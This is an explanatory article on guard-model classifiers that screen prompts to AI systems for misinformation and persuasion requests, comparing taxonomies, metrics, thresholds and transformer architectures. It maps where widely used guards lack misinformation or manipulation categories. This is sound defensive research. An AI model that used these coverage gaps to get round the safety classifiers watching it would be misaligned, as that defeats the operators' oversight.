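# Classifiers that detect requests for persuasion and misinformation in prompts to AI systems

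## What does a content-safety classifier look for in a prompt?

A guard model is a classifier that checks whether a message to or from an AI system breaks a content policy. The policy is a set of written rules, usually with a list of harm categories (a taxonomy) such as violence, self-harm or fraud. Nearly all current guard models are transformers, the same kind of neural network that chatbots use. A guard model only labels the message "safe" or "unsafe", often with the name of a category, and other software acts on that label.

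Some policies have a category for misinformation, meaning false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false. Some also restrict certain kinds of persuasion, meaning attempts to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Both are hard to recognise in a prompt.

A developer can place a guard model before the main model, after it, or both. An input guard can stop a bad request before the main model spends any computing on it, while an output guard can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a technical report on one output guard, points out that harmful text may already be on the user's screen by the time a guard has judged the finished answer. The guard it describes scores the answer while the main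 model is still writing it.

Developers also review conversations afterwards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company does this alongside real-time detection. The real-time classifiers are versions of its Claude models, prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations. Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and searches the summaries for patterns across an account, to find behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion through fake identities, fabricated content or deceptive amplification.

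Applications don't always block a flagged prompt. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the report on an earlier guard that reads only prompts, leaves enforcement to the application, which may allow the prompt, block it, log it, ask the user for clarification or send it to a human reviewer. Anthropic sometimes adds instructions to Claude's system prompt (the standing text that precedes a conversation) to steer the answer, and stops the answer only in a narrow set of cases.

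### From platform moderation to Llama Guard

Guard models developed from the tools websites use to screen comments and posts. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the system behind OpenAI's moderation service, a transformer that scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The system had no category for misinformation or persuasion.

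In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a model that changed how developers build content-safety classifiers. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued that existing moderation tools fell short for chatbots. The tools did not distinguish the risk in a user's message from the risk in the AI's reply. Each enforced one fixed policy, and developers could not retrain them because they had access only through a paid interface. The tools also used small transformers, which were less capable than large language models.

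The Meta team built Llama Guard from Llama 2, a general language model with seven billion parameters, and put the policy into its instructions. Each input contains numbered categories with plain descriptions of what is safe and unsafe, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI's, the conversation itself, and the required answer format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. For some training examples, the team deleted the violated category from the instructions and changed the correct answer to "safe", which taught the model to apply only the categories listed in its instructions. "Unsafe" therefore means that the conversation violates the policy in the instructions, and an operator can try out a new rule by editing that policy.

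Llama Guard's original six categories, which ranged from violence and hate to criminal planning, also left out misinformation and persuasion. Other developers soon built on the design. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) traces this development through four later classifiers. WildGuard targets adversarial prompts, ShieldGemma and PolyGuard extended coverage to more languages and policies, and Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose status depends on the policy.

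### Judging a prompt and judging a response

Inan and colleagues treated prompt classification and response classification as two tasks because users mostly ask for things and AI systems mostly supply them. The difference is large for misinformation. A reviewer can check the statements in a response against evidence, but a prompt usually contains a request, which is neither true nor false. Someone who types "write an article saying that vaccines cause autism" has asserted nothing about vaccines. The classifier has to judge what text the user wants and, as far as the wording shows, why. It has to do this before anyone knows whether the main model will comply, refuse or correct the user.

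Judgments of a prompt and of the response to it can differ widely. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and had another model judge whether each response complied with a malicious intent. They had checked that judge against two people on 1,050 cases. About 53% of the prompts were labeled "malicious" in their source datasets, but only 8.5% drew a harmful response from at least one model, and only 18 prompts drew one from all seven. The prompt's label matched the response's label in 50.46% of the 41,944 prompt-response pairs.

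That figure overstates the gap for ordinary harmful requests. More than four in five of the "malicious" prompts were prompt injections (attempts to override a system's instructions), for which the two labels mostly measured different things. The experiment also had no separate results for misinformation. The main cause of the mismatch, safe responses to prompts labeled malicious, still applies, because a classifier that sees only the prompt cannot take into account whether the main model would decline.

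A response can also help a guard interpret the request. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a prompt that a guard passes when given the prompt alone but correctly flags when also given the response. But a good score on classifying responses is weak evidence that a guard uses them. According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, nearly every harmful response in typical test collections is harmful from its first word, so a guard can score well by judging the prompt and ignoring the response.

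Input guards can also react to a prompt's vocabulary instead of its intent. Terms such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern" occur both in plans for arson and in the work of fire investigators. *HaloGuard 1.0* addresses this with training prompts generated in pairs that share a topic and vocabulary and differ only in intent or framing. Its training collection contains more harmless prompts from near the boundary (602,769) than harmful ones (440,545). The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for its own tests similarly separates a request for help with something harmful, a message that itself contains harmful content, and a "benign mention" of a sensitive subject for purposes such as education, news, fiction or prevention.

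A classifier can infer a user's purpose when the prompt contains evidence of it. An arsonist and a fire investigator, for example, usually want different information. But someone who wants to spread a false story may want exactly the same text as someone who wants to teach a class about false stories.

### Five example prompts

Five prompts illustrate the problem, and later sections return to them by letter:

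- (a) "Do vaccines cause autism?"
- (b) A request for a news article saying that vaccines cause autism.
- (c) The same request, with the explanation that the article is for a media-literacy class.
- (d) A request for a fundraising email for a named candidate.
- (e) A request for ten posts written as if by ten different local voters.

Prompt (a) contains the vocabulary of a well-known false claim, but it is a question, and the accurate answer is no. Blocking it would keep a correction from someone who may need one. A classifier that responded to the topic alone would mainly catch people looking for information, at least during elections. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that most people came to Claude for information, such as how to register or where candidates stood.

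In (b), the user states the false conclusion and asks for it in a format that readers tend to trust. This is the clearest case of a request for misinformation. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. Whether (b) is also a request for disinformation depends on what the user believes and plans to do, and the prompt contains no information about either.

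Prompt (c) adds only a purpose, which may be real, but anyone who has had (b) refused can type it too. If the main model complies with both prompts, the two articles could be identical, and an output guard that reads only the article could not tell them apart. Here the prompt contains information that the response lacks, although the classifier cannot verify it.

The email in (d) is open persuasion on behalf of a real campaign and need not contain anything false, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the written policy. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test that pairs 300 harmful election requests with 300 legitimate ones, and creating campaign content is among the legitimate ones. An earlier Anthropic rule, which appears in Anthropic's *Identifiers of AI-generated material*, listed political campaigning and lobbying among prohibited business uses.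 A consultancy asking for the email would have broken the older rule, but its request would count as legitimate under the newer test.

The ten posts in (e) might each express a reasonable opinion in accurate terms, but together they could deceive readers into believing that ten neighbours had spoken when one person had. A novelist or a teacher could want the same ten voices, so even here the prompt does not show whether the user intends to deceive anyone. A careful operator would instead send ten separate requests for one post each, which would look harmless one by one, so later review matters for this category. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) reports the ban of an actor who ran influence networks for several clients, and credits classifiers together with techniques for finding patterns across large volumes of conversations.

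Prompts (d) and (e) are requests for persuasive text aimed at other people, and "persuasion" has that meaning from here on. "Persuasion in a prompt" can also mean a user's attempt to talk the model into something it would otherwise refuse, which is a form of jailbreaking and a different detection problem.

### Measuring a classifier's mistakes

Suppose that a guard model reads 1,000 prompts, of which 50 truly violate the policy. The counts below are invented.

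| | Violates the policy | Does not violate it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of violating prompts that the classifier flags (40 of 50, or 0.80). Precision is the share of flagged prompts that violate the policy (40 of 60, or 0.67). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the classifier flags (20 of 950, or 2.1%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.73 here. Many guard models give each prompt a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a prompt is flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false-positive rate but never reduces either.

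The harmonic mean stays low when either of its parts is low. On the prompts in Llama Guard's own test set, Inan and colleagues measured a precision of 0.874 for OpenAI's moderation tool and 0.880 for Llama Guard, almost the same. The recall figures were 0.250 and 0.864, and F1 came out at 0.389 and 0.872. (The comparison favoured Llama Guard, because the test followed Meta's taxonomy, and it concerned harmful prompts in general.)

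Accuracy is less useful. The classifier in the table labels 970 of 1,000 prompts correctly, but one that never flagged anything would label 950 correctly. The problem worsens as violations get rarer. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. They stopped relying on the rate at which auditors agreed with annotators because adding obviously harmless examples could make it arbitrarily high. Instead, they calculated F1 on samples rich in likely violations.

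A classifier's precision depends on how common violations are. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) put requests that broke its election rules at about 0.002% of conversations. If prompts violated a policy at that rate, a million prompts would include 20 violations, and the classifier in the table would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag about 21,000 other prompts. Precision measured on a test set that is half violations is therefore a poor guide to precision in live traffic.

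Kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The same table can serve as an example if its rows are one annotator's labels and its columns are another's. The two annotators agree on 97% of prompts. One marks 6% as violating and the other 5%, so if they labelled at random at those rates, they would still agree 89.6% of the time (0.06 × 0.05 + 0.94 × 0.95). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.970 − 0.896) ÷ (1 − 0.896), or 0.71.

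Kappa is also lower than raw agreement for real labels. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, the two human annotators agreed on 92.57% of the responses they checked, with a kappa of 0.66. Prompt labels and response labels agreed in 50.46% of cases, with a kappa of 0.06.

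## Which classifiers have a category for misinformation or persuasion?

A guard model can score misinformation only if its taxonomy includes a category for it, and many taxonomies don't. Some cover false information in general, while others cover only false claims about politics or elections. Several moderation tools from large cloud companies have no misinformation category. Persuasion is rarely a named category.

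Developers may use a category to generate training prompts, list it in the guard's instructions, or have the guard name it in the verdict, but few do all three.

### Misinformation as a group of its own

*WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) makes misinformation one of the four top-level groups in its taxonomy, alongside privacy, harmful language and malicious uses. The group has two subcategories, "False or Misleading Information" and "Material Harm by Misinformation". Judging by the names, the first covers any falsehood and the second covers falsehoods that cause concrete damage, so a request for a false article about vaccines could belong to either.

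WildGuard's developers used these categories to write training prompts. For each subcategory, they listed narrow topics by hand. They then gave GPT-4 a topic and the subcategory's definition, and asked it to write realistic requests that an AI system should refuse. Misinformation accounts for 5,566 training examples, about 13% of those built from harmful synthetic prompts. It also accounts for 89 of the 754 harmful prompts in the test set.

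The finished WildGuard model does not output any of these categories. It only classifies whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. An operator therefore cannot use its output to block requests for violence while allowing requests for misinformation.

None of WildGuard's 13 subcategories is about persuasion. The nearest are "Fraud & Assisting Illegal Activities" and "Encouraging Unethical/Unsafe Actions", but both names refer to what the audience does or loses, so a dishonest appeal for a lawful cause fits neither.

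*SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of unsafe questions for testing chatbots, has a much finer taxonomy. Its six domains are divided into 16 tasks, and those into more than 60 categories. One domain, "Misinformation Harms", covers the spread of false beliefs, such as historical revisionism and science denialism, and the erosion of trust in public information, which includes medical and legal advice.

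SALAD-Bench has a domain called "Misinformation Harms", but it also puts false content in other domains. Fake news and social media rumours come under "Information & Safety Harms", along with government secrets and leaks of financial data. The "Disinformation" category is in the "Malicious Use" domain, along with scams, fake reviews and academic dishonesty. That domain also includes defamation, which the benchmark defines as spreading false information to damage a reputation. Results for "Misinformation Harms" alone would therefore leave out fake news and disinformation.

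SALAD-Bench is one of the few taxonomies that use the word "persuasion". One of its 16 tasks is "Persuasion and manipulation", which it defines as exploiting a person's trust or pressuring them into things they do not want to do. This task has only two categories, self-harm and psychological manipulation, so it covers pressure on an individual. Attempts to sway the public belong to a different task, "Influence operations", whose categories are manipulation of public opinion, campaign materials and illegitimate surveillance.

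The team also trained a classifier, MD-Judge, to apply this taxonomy. It takes a question together with the chatbot's answer and classifies the answer, so it is not a prompt classifier. Its instructions describe the 16 tasks but not the finer categories, so campaign materials and surveillance fall under the same task.

### Misinformation attached to politics

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), from a team at the chip company NVIDIA, describes a dataset whose misinformation category came from its annotators. The team first chose 12 core categories that overlapped with established taxonomies, including those of OpenAI, Google and Llama Guard, because the overlap made evaluation simpler. Annotators who found unsafe content that fitted none of the 12 could mark it "Other" and describe the hazard themselves. The team later sorted these descriptions into nine more categories, including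 "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy", "Manipulation" and "Fraud/Deception".

This history suggests that omissions can spread when developers start from the categories that existing tools share. Ghosh and colleagues found the gap because they gave annotators a place to write down what those categories missed. They add that there are few examples of the new categories.

The category name "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy" could mean political misinformation, or it could mean anything political as well as anything false. The instructions for the team's guard model do not clarify which. One version describes what the AI should and should not do in each of the 12 core categories, but only names the nine later ones, including this one.

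Ghosh and colleagues had some evidence that category names were enough without descriptions. A guard trained with the names of all the categories reached an average F1 of 0.803, against 0.793 for one trained with full descriptions of the core categories. With extra training data on refusals, the scores were 0.808 and 0.812 respectively. They suspected that the underlying language model could already recognize the hazards from their names. However, these scores cover harmful content in general, and people disagree more about where manipulation begins than about what counts as malware. With only a name, the boundary of the manipulation category depends on the model.

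NVIDIA's newer guard, which also takes images as input, inherited the taxonomy. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) prints the guard's default instructions, which list 24 numbered entries without defining them. The list includes "Manipulation" (15), "Fraud/Deception" (16) and "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy" (19). The team added "Economic Harm" to cover financial fraud and market manipulation, among other things, so an investment scam could now fit both that category and "Fraud/Deception". Unlike WildGuard, this guard can name the categories that a prompt violates, and operators can replace the default list with their own categories or written policy.

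The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of guard models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a far more exact definition. Its category "Politically Sensitive Topics" covers deliberately inventing or spreading falsehoods about public figures, history or government actions. The claim must also be provably untrue and likely to deceive the public or harm society.

The category's name is misleading, because the definition covers only false statements about sensitive political subjects. It would include a fabricated quotation from a president, but not a false claim that vaccines cause autism, unless the text also accused the government of hiding the link.

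A second Qwen3Guard category, "Unethical Acts", includes "misinformation regarding ethics" alongside bias, insults, threats, defamation and extremism, among other things. The phrase is unclear, but it resembles a label for misinformation about ethics, laws and safety in BeaverTails, a question-and-answer dataset on which the Qwen team tested its models. Because the category's list is open-ended, Qwen3Guard could place almost any objectionable falsehood in it. The taxonomy does not mention persuasion or manipulation.

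The Qwen policy also has a general rule for prompts. The guard should identify both attempts to elicit unsafe responses and "queries that raise potentially harmful topics". Under the second part, the guard might flag a sincere question about a well-known falsehood.

*SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard from Ant Group, another Chinese company, with eight top-level categories, including "politically sensitive content" and "cybersecurity and information manipulation". Political rumours are among the finer categories. The guard is designed to follow whatever rules the operator supplies, with this taxonomy as the default. It may label a harm safe if no active rule covers it, so misinformation can pass if the operator leaves out the relevant rule.

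### Llama Guard and elections

Later versions of Llama Guard follow a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The list includes "Elections", which Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3 (2024) defines as factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes, including when, where and how people vote.

The definition covers only a very small part of political misinformation. It includes a false polling date but not a false story about a candidate's health, although that story might fall under the separate defamation category. The definition also refers to responses that contain incorrect information, so to apply it to a prompt, a guard has to infer what response the user is asking for.

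In the model card, Meta warns that some categories, such as elections, defamation and intellectual property, may require factual, up-to-date knowledge. It recommends more complex systems for applications that are highly sensitive to these hazards. For example, if a county moved a polling place last week, that change won't be in the fixed collection of text a guard learned from.

MLCommons later changed its list of hazards. AILuminate, the 2025 version of its benchmark, has 12 hazards and no separate entry for elections, which it puts under specialised advice with financial, health and legal advice.

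### Tools with neither category

Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LIONGUARD 2*, compared the categories of several moderation systems while building a guard for the Singapore government. Four widely available services turn out to have no category called misinformation or persuasion:

| Service | Main categories |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | Harassment, hate, illicit behaviour, self-harm, sexual content, violence |
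| Azure AI Content Safety | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, dangerous content |

Google's ShieldGemma, a guard model that developers can download, has four categories, and they cover the same ground as Model Armor's.

A tool without a misinformation category may still flag some requests for false content because they fit another category. A scam email could count as misconduct or illicit behaviour, and a false story about an ethnic group could count as hate. But the tool has no category for a false story about vaccines that insults nobody and breaks no law.

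The Singapore team's own guard has six categories: hateful content, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and misconduct. Tan and colleagues say they fitted the taxonomy to their organisation's needs, and they encourage other developers to start from their own use case. The guard may therefore lack a misinformation category because the organisation didn't need one, not because the team judged misinformation harmless or impossible to detect.

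Developers often test guard models on a dataset that OpenAI released with its moderation research, as Rao and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues and the Qwen team did. When Ghosh and colleagues matched the dataset's eight harm labels to their own taxonomy, none corresponded to "Manipulation" or "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy". A high F1 score on this dataset is therefore no evidence that a guard model detects either kind of content.

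### The five example prompts under three wordings

The differences in wording lead to different verdicts on the same prompt. The table shows the verdict that the wording of each of three taxonomies suggests for the five example prompts. A trained model may classify them differently.

| Prompt | SALAD-Bench | Qwen3Guard | Nemotron 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Question about vaccines and autism | No category | No category, but the rule on harmful topics might apply | Unclear |
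| (b) News article with the false claim | Science denialism | Unethical Acts, if anything | Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy |
| (c) The same article for a class | As for (b) | As for (b) | As for (b) |
| (d) Fundraising email for a candidate | Campaign materials | No category | Unclear |
| (e) Ten posts from ten invented voters | Manipulation of public opinion | Unethical Acts, if anything | Manipulation |

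The fundraising email in (d) produces the most disagreement. SALAD-Bench lists "Campaign materials" among its unsafe categories, under influence operations. Read literally, this covers an ordinary email from an honest campaign, but the benchmark's longer description says "manipulating campaign materials", which suggests that the category is meant for something worse. Under Qwen3Guard's definition the email is safe because nothing in it is false. Nemotron 3.5 puts a slash between "Political" and "Misinformation", which leaves it unclear whether "Political" stands alone, in which case the email belongs to the category, or only modifies "Misinformation", in which case it doesn't.

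Prompt (b) clearly fits the categories in SALAD-Bench and Nemotron 3.5, as well as WildGuard's "False or Misleading Information". Qwen3Guard's detailed definition doesn't cover it because of its subject. The definition would apply if the user asked for an article saying that a named health minister took bribes to hide a link between vaccines and autism, because that request would concern a public figure.

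For (c), none of the three wordings has an exception for teaching. Qwen3Guard's definition comes closest because it requires a risk of public deception, which a classroom exercise on a political falsehood might not pose. The definition does not cover vaccines, so that condition makes no difference for them.

The posts in (e) may all be accurate, so a category for false information applies only if a guard treats the invented authors as part of the information. WildGuard's word "misleading" could be read that way. SALAD-Bench and Nemotron 3.5 avoid the problem because they have categories for manipulation.

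Llama Guard 3's "Elections" category covers none of the five. Although (d) and (e) are about elections, neither asks for false information about how to vote.

### What is lost when developers merge datasets

Singh and colleagues point out that AI developers have no common standard for harm categories, and that each dataset and guard model defines its own labels. Developers still want to combine datasets, because labelled examples are expensive, and to compare guards that follow different policies. Both tasks require mapping one taxonomy to another, and these mappings often leave out misinformation.

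Tan and colleagues compared their guard with six other systems by matching every system's categories to their own six and ignoring predictions in any other category. Llama Guard 3's "Elections" category had no match, so if Llama Guard correctly flagged a false polling date under it, the flag did not count. BeaverTails' label for misinformation about ethics, laws and safety has no obvious counterpart among the six either. The resulting scores may compare the guards fairly on hate or self-harm, but they don't measure how well each one detects false claims.

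The same team also trained on 2,558 texts from WildGuard's training data after language models had relabelled them. WildGuard's taxonomy has a category for requests for fake news. In the six-category scheme, such a request can be relabelled as misconduct, whose milder level is "not socially acceptable", or as safe. Someone with only the merged dataset cannot tell which misconduct examples were originally labelled as misinformation.

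WildGuard's developers added 1,888 prompts from real chatbot conversations to its training data, half of them harmful and half benign, and used OpenAI's moderation tool to label them. That tool has no misinformation category. If a real user had asked for the article in (b), the tool would probably have passed the request, which could then have entered the training data as an example of a harmless prompt. These prompts are only about 2% of the 86,759 training examples, so the effect is probably small, but they resemble live use more closely than the rest of the data does.

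Other mappings keep the examples but merge the categories. ReasoningShield, a guard that checks the reasoning models write before they answer, puts fraud, fake news and manipulation in a single class. Ghosh and colleagues did something similar in one experiment, in which they trained a guard on the 12 core categories and moved everything else into "Other". A score for such a class can be high for the wrong reason. Suppose that a class contains 90 requests for help with fraud and 10 for fake news. A guard that catches every fraud request and no fake news has a recall of 90%, and nothing in that figure reveals the failure. (The numbers are invented.)

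SingGuard's developers reduce the errors with a more careful procedure. They first use a table to map the old labels to their own. A language model then independently checks each example against the new definitions, and the developers have the example relabelled if it fails. Several models must also agree on whether each newly labelled example is safe or unsafe, and on its category. On a set with human labels, this process reached an accuracy of over 0.9 for the choice between safe and unsafe, but that figure does not cover the choice of category. The procedure also discards examples on which the models disagree about safety, which probably include requests like (c) and (e).

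Even categories with similar names can contain different material. Ghosh and colleagues compared the topics in their dataset, Aegis 2.0, with those in WildGuard's. Both had many prompts about health, including vaccines. Aegis 2.0 also had many about politics and elections but few about climate change, and WildGuard had the reverse. The comparison covered all the prompts, not just those about misinformation, but it suggests that a guard trained on one dataset would have seen few examples of some of the misinformation in the other.

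### Political falsehoods and manipulation

Developers most often link misinformation to politics. Aegis 2.0 and Nemotron 3.5 put politics and misinformation in one category, Qwen3Guard's fullest definition covers only misinformation about governments, history and public figures, and Llama Guard 3 covers only misinformation about how elections are run. WildGuard and SALAD-Bench are the exceptions. Both drew on research by Laura Weidinger and colleagues into the social risks of AI, in which misinformation is a harm whatever its subject. A guard whose taxonomy links misinformation to politics may therefore lack clear instructions about a false medical claim.

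Most of these taxonomies cover persuasion only as manipulation, or not at all. The label "Manipulation" implies that the influence is wrongful, but the guard still has to classify which requests qualify. The only category for open, honest persuasion is SALAD-Bench's "Campaign materials". A guard that blocks the fundraising email in (d) must therefore classify it as something other than persuasion, such as manipulation, misinformation or a sensitive political topic.

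## How does a transformer turn a prompt into a verdict?

A transformer works on numbers, so the software first splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in each one a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. For example, the word "cause" starts with the same vector in every prompt, but after a few layers its vector also carries information about the words around it.

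Developers build guard models from two kinds of transformer, encoders and decoders. In an encoder, each token draws on every other token, while in a decoder, the kind behind chatbots, each token draws only on the tokens before it, because the model learns by predicting the next one.

### Encoders with a classification head

An encoder guard needs one vector for the whole prompt. Developers usually take the vector of a special token at the start of the text or average the vectors of all the tokens, a step known as pooling. A small final layer, the classification head, then turns the pooled vector h into a raw score, or logit, for each category, and the sigmoid function turns each logit into a probability:

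z = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Each category has its own list of learned weights, w, and its own learned constant, b. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2 gives 0.88. The probabilities of different categories don't have to add up to 1, so prompt (e), the request for ten posts by ten invented voters, could score high for both misinformation and political manipulation.

During training, a loss function measures how wrong the probabilities are, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce it. The usual choice is binary cross-entropy, summed over the categories:

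L = −Σ [ y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p) ]

The label y is 1 if the prompt belongs to the category and 0 if not. Suppose annotators labelled prompt (b), the request for an article saying that vaccines cause autism, as misinformation and nothing else. A guard gives it 0.80 for misinformation, 0.10 for political manipulation and 0.05 for violence. The loss is 0.22 + 0.11 + 0.05, or 0.38. If the guard had given misinformation only 0.10, that category alone would have added 2.30 to the loss, which is why confident mistakes change the weights most.

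HarmAug-Guard is a simple example, with one harmfulness score and no categories. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, describe how they made it by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The large model, or teacher, was Llama Guard 3, with eight billion parameters. The student was DeBERTa, an encoder with 435 million. Its loss has two parts:

L = (1 − λ) × D + λ × BCE

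D measures how far the student's output is from the teacher's, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy against the dataset's own label. The team weighted the two parts equally by setting λ to 0.5. They found that copying the teacher's yes-or-no verdicts worked better than copying its probabilities. Some training examples paired a harmful instruction with an empty response so that the student would also learn to judge prompts without a response.

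A distilled guard also inherits its teacher's policy. Llama Guard 3's only category for false information concerns how elections work, so it may well judge prompt (b) safe. But the student was also trained on WildGuard's data, which labels such requests harmful. When the teacher's verdict is "safe" and the label is "harmful", the two parts of the loss have equal weight but favor opposite answers, so the total is lowest when the student outputs 0.5. Distillation could leave a guard undecided about false medical claims even if its overall scores are good.

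An ordinary classification head has a fixed list of categories. GLiGuard, an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters by Zaratiana and colleagues, instead takes the category names as part of its input, placed before the prompt with a marker in front of each name. After the last layer, one small shared network converts the vector at each marker into that category's logit. An operator can therefore choose among the trained categories without retraining the model.

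GLiGuard's 14 harm categories include both subjects. "Misinformation" covers demonstrably false claims presented as fact, including claims about health, science and elections. "Political Manipulation" covers coordinated influence operations, fake grassroots campaigns and deceptive political propaganda. Prompt (b) clearly fits "Misinformation" and prompt (e) clearly fits "Political Manipulation". Few other guards have taxonomies that cover both prompts this clearly.

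GLiGuard combines its scores into one verdict by flagging a prompt if the overall safe-or-unsafe score comes out unsafe or if any harm category reaches 0.5. Counting the harm categories raised the average F1 on five sets of test prompts from 0.870 to 0.877, but on OpenAI's test set it lowered F1 from 0.730 to 0.690. Each added category can catch a harmful prompt that the overall score missed, but it can also wrongly flag a harmless one.

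### Generative guards

A generative guard is a decoder that writes its verdict as text. Given a template like Llama Guard's, which contains the policy and the conversation, the model predicts the next token by calculating a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Inan and colleagues chose the answers "safe" and "unsafe" for Llama Guard partly because each is a single token for that model, so the first predicted token contains the verdict.

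The software can turn the logits of those two tokens into a score. If u is the logit for "unsafe" and s the logit for "safe", then

P(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − s)))

Only the difference between the logits matters. *PSRT* (2025), a paper on speeding up guard models that reason, uses this fact in one of its proofs. The formula is the same sigmoid that an encoder uses, with u − s in place of z.

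If the logits for a prompt are 1.2 for "unsafe" and 0.4 for "safe", the difference is 0.8, which gives "unsafe" a probability of about 0.69. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the prompt, but one with a threshold of 0.8 would let it pass. For the probability to reach 0.8, the difference between the logits would have to be about 1.39.

A model's vocabulary can contain several tokens for the same answer, with or without a capital letter or a leading space. *Granite Guardian* (2024), the report on IBM's family of guards that answer "Yes" or "No", adds up the probabilities of all these variants among the most likely tokens before comparing the two answers.

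Developers train generative guards with the same loss as other language models, −ln P(correct token), summed over the tokens of the answer. If the correct answer is "unsafe" followed by a category code, the loss penalizes a wrong verdict and a wrong code separately. Getting a probability for each category takes more work than with an encoder. Inan and colleagues put one category at a time in the template and read its score from the first token. A guard with 14 categories would need 14 runs, while GLiGuard scores all of its categories in one run.

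A generative guard predicts its verdict after processing the whole prompt, so the verdict can take into account a media-literacy class that the user mentions only in the last sentence, as in prompt (c). This makes two-way attention, which Zaratiana and colleagues count among the advantages of encoders, a smaller advantage than it sounds.

Lee and colleagues compared models of similar sizes. With the same training data, their DeBERTa encoder reached an average F1 of 0.736, and a decoder with 494 million parameters reached 0.691. But BERT-large, an older encoder with 335 million parameters, reached 0.686. How well a model was prepared before safety training seems to matter at least as much as the direction of its attention.

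### What a score means

A guard's score can be read as a probability only if the guard is well calibrated, meaning that 69% of prompts with a score of 0.69 violate the policy. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a paper on fast input filters, lists uncalibrated scores among the weaknesses of many generative guards. An operator therefore has to choose a threshold by testing it on labelled prompts, ideally from the operator's own traffic.

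*HarmAug-Guard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, gives that model a default threshold of 0.5. The same threshold can produce very different error rates on different sets of prompts. At 0.5, the guard wrongly flagged 3.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 28.8% of those in OR-Bench, two test collections that both include harmless prompts resembling harmful ones.

A guard can also rank prompts well but have a badly placed threshold. Researchers measure ranking with the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every possible threshold. In *Safety Reconstructed*'s (2026) tests, Qwen3Guard had the best average on this measure, but on prompts from two of the test sets, its F1 at a fixed threshold was lower than that of LLaDA-Guard, the model the paper introduces. An operator can fix this by moving the threshold if the guard supplies a score. WildGuard's software does not give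 a probability, as Lee and colleagues note, so its users cannot adjust the threshold.

Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", works as a threshold with two settings. Controversial prompts count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the generative model with eight billion parameters had an F1 of 0.914 in strict mode and 0.760 in loose mode on the Aegis test set. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages with more permissive labels, its F1 was 0.689 in strict mode and 0.828 in loose mode. Prompts such as (c) and (d) are likely to be labelled controversial, so the choice of mode could decide most of the verdicts on them.

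### Heads that judge every token

The Qwen team also built Stream Qwen3Guard, a version that keeps the decoder but attaches classification heads to the last layer's vectors instead of writing an answer. Because attention is one-way, the vectors of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives. The guard can therefore check a response as the main model writes it, without reprocessing the earlier tokens.

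One set of heads classifies the user's prompt and another classifies the response. Each set outputs a severity (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category. The guard classifies the prompt only at the marker that ends the user's turn, because the whole request is available at that position. For responses, it produces a verdict after every token, and the software flags the response only when two tokens in a row get an unsafe or controversial verdict.

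The category probabilities add up to 1, so a higher probability for one category means a lower probability for the others, unlike in an encoder with separate sigmoids. A request for invented voters who spread a false story would have to go into a single category.

The prompt loss is the cross-entropy for severity plus the cross-entropy for the category. The response loss adds the same two terms at each token and averages them over the T tokens of the response:

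L = (1/T) × Σ (severity loss + category loss)

The category term counts only if the correct severity is controversial or unsafe.

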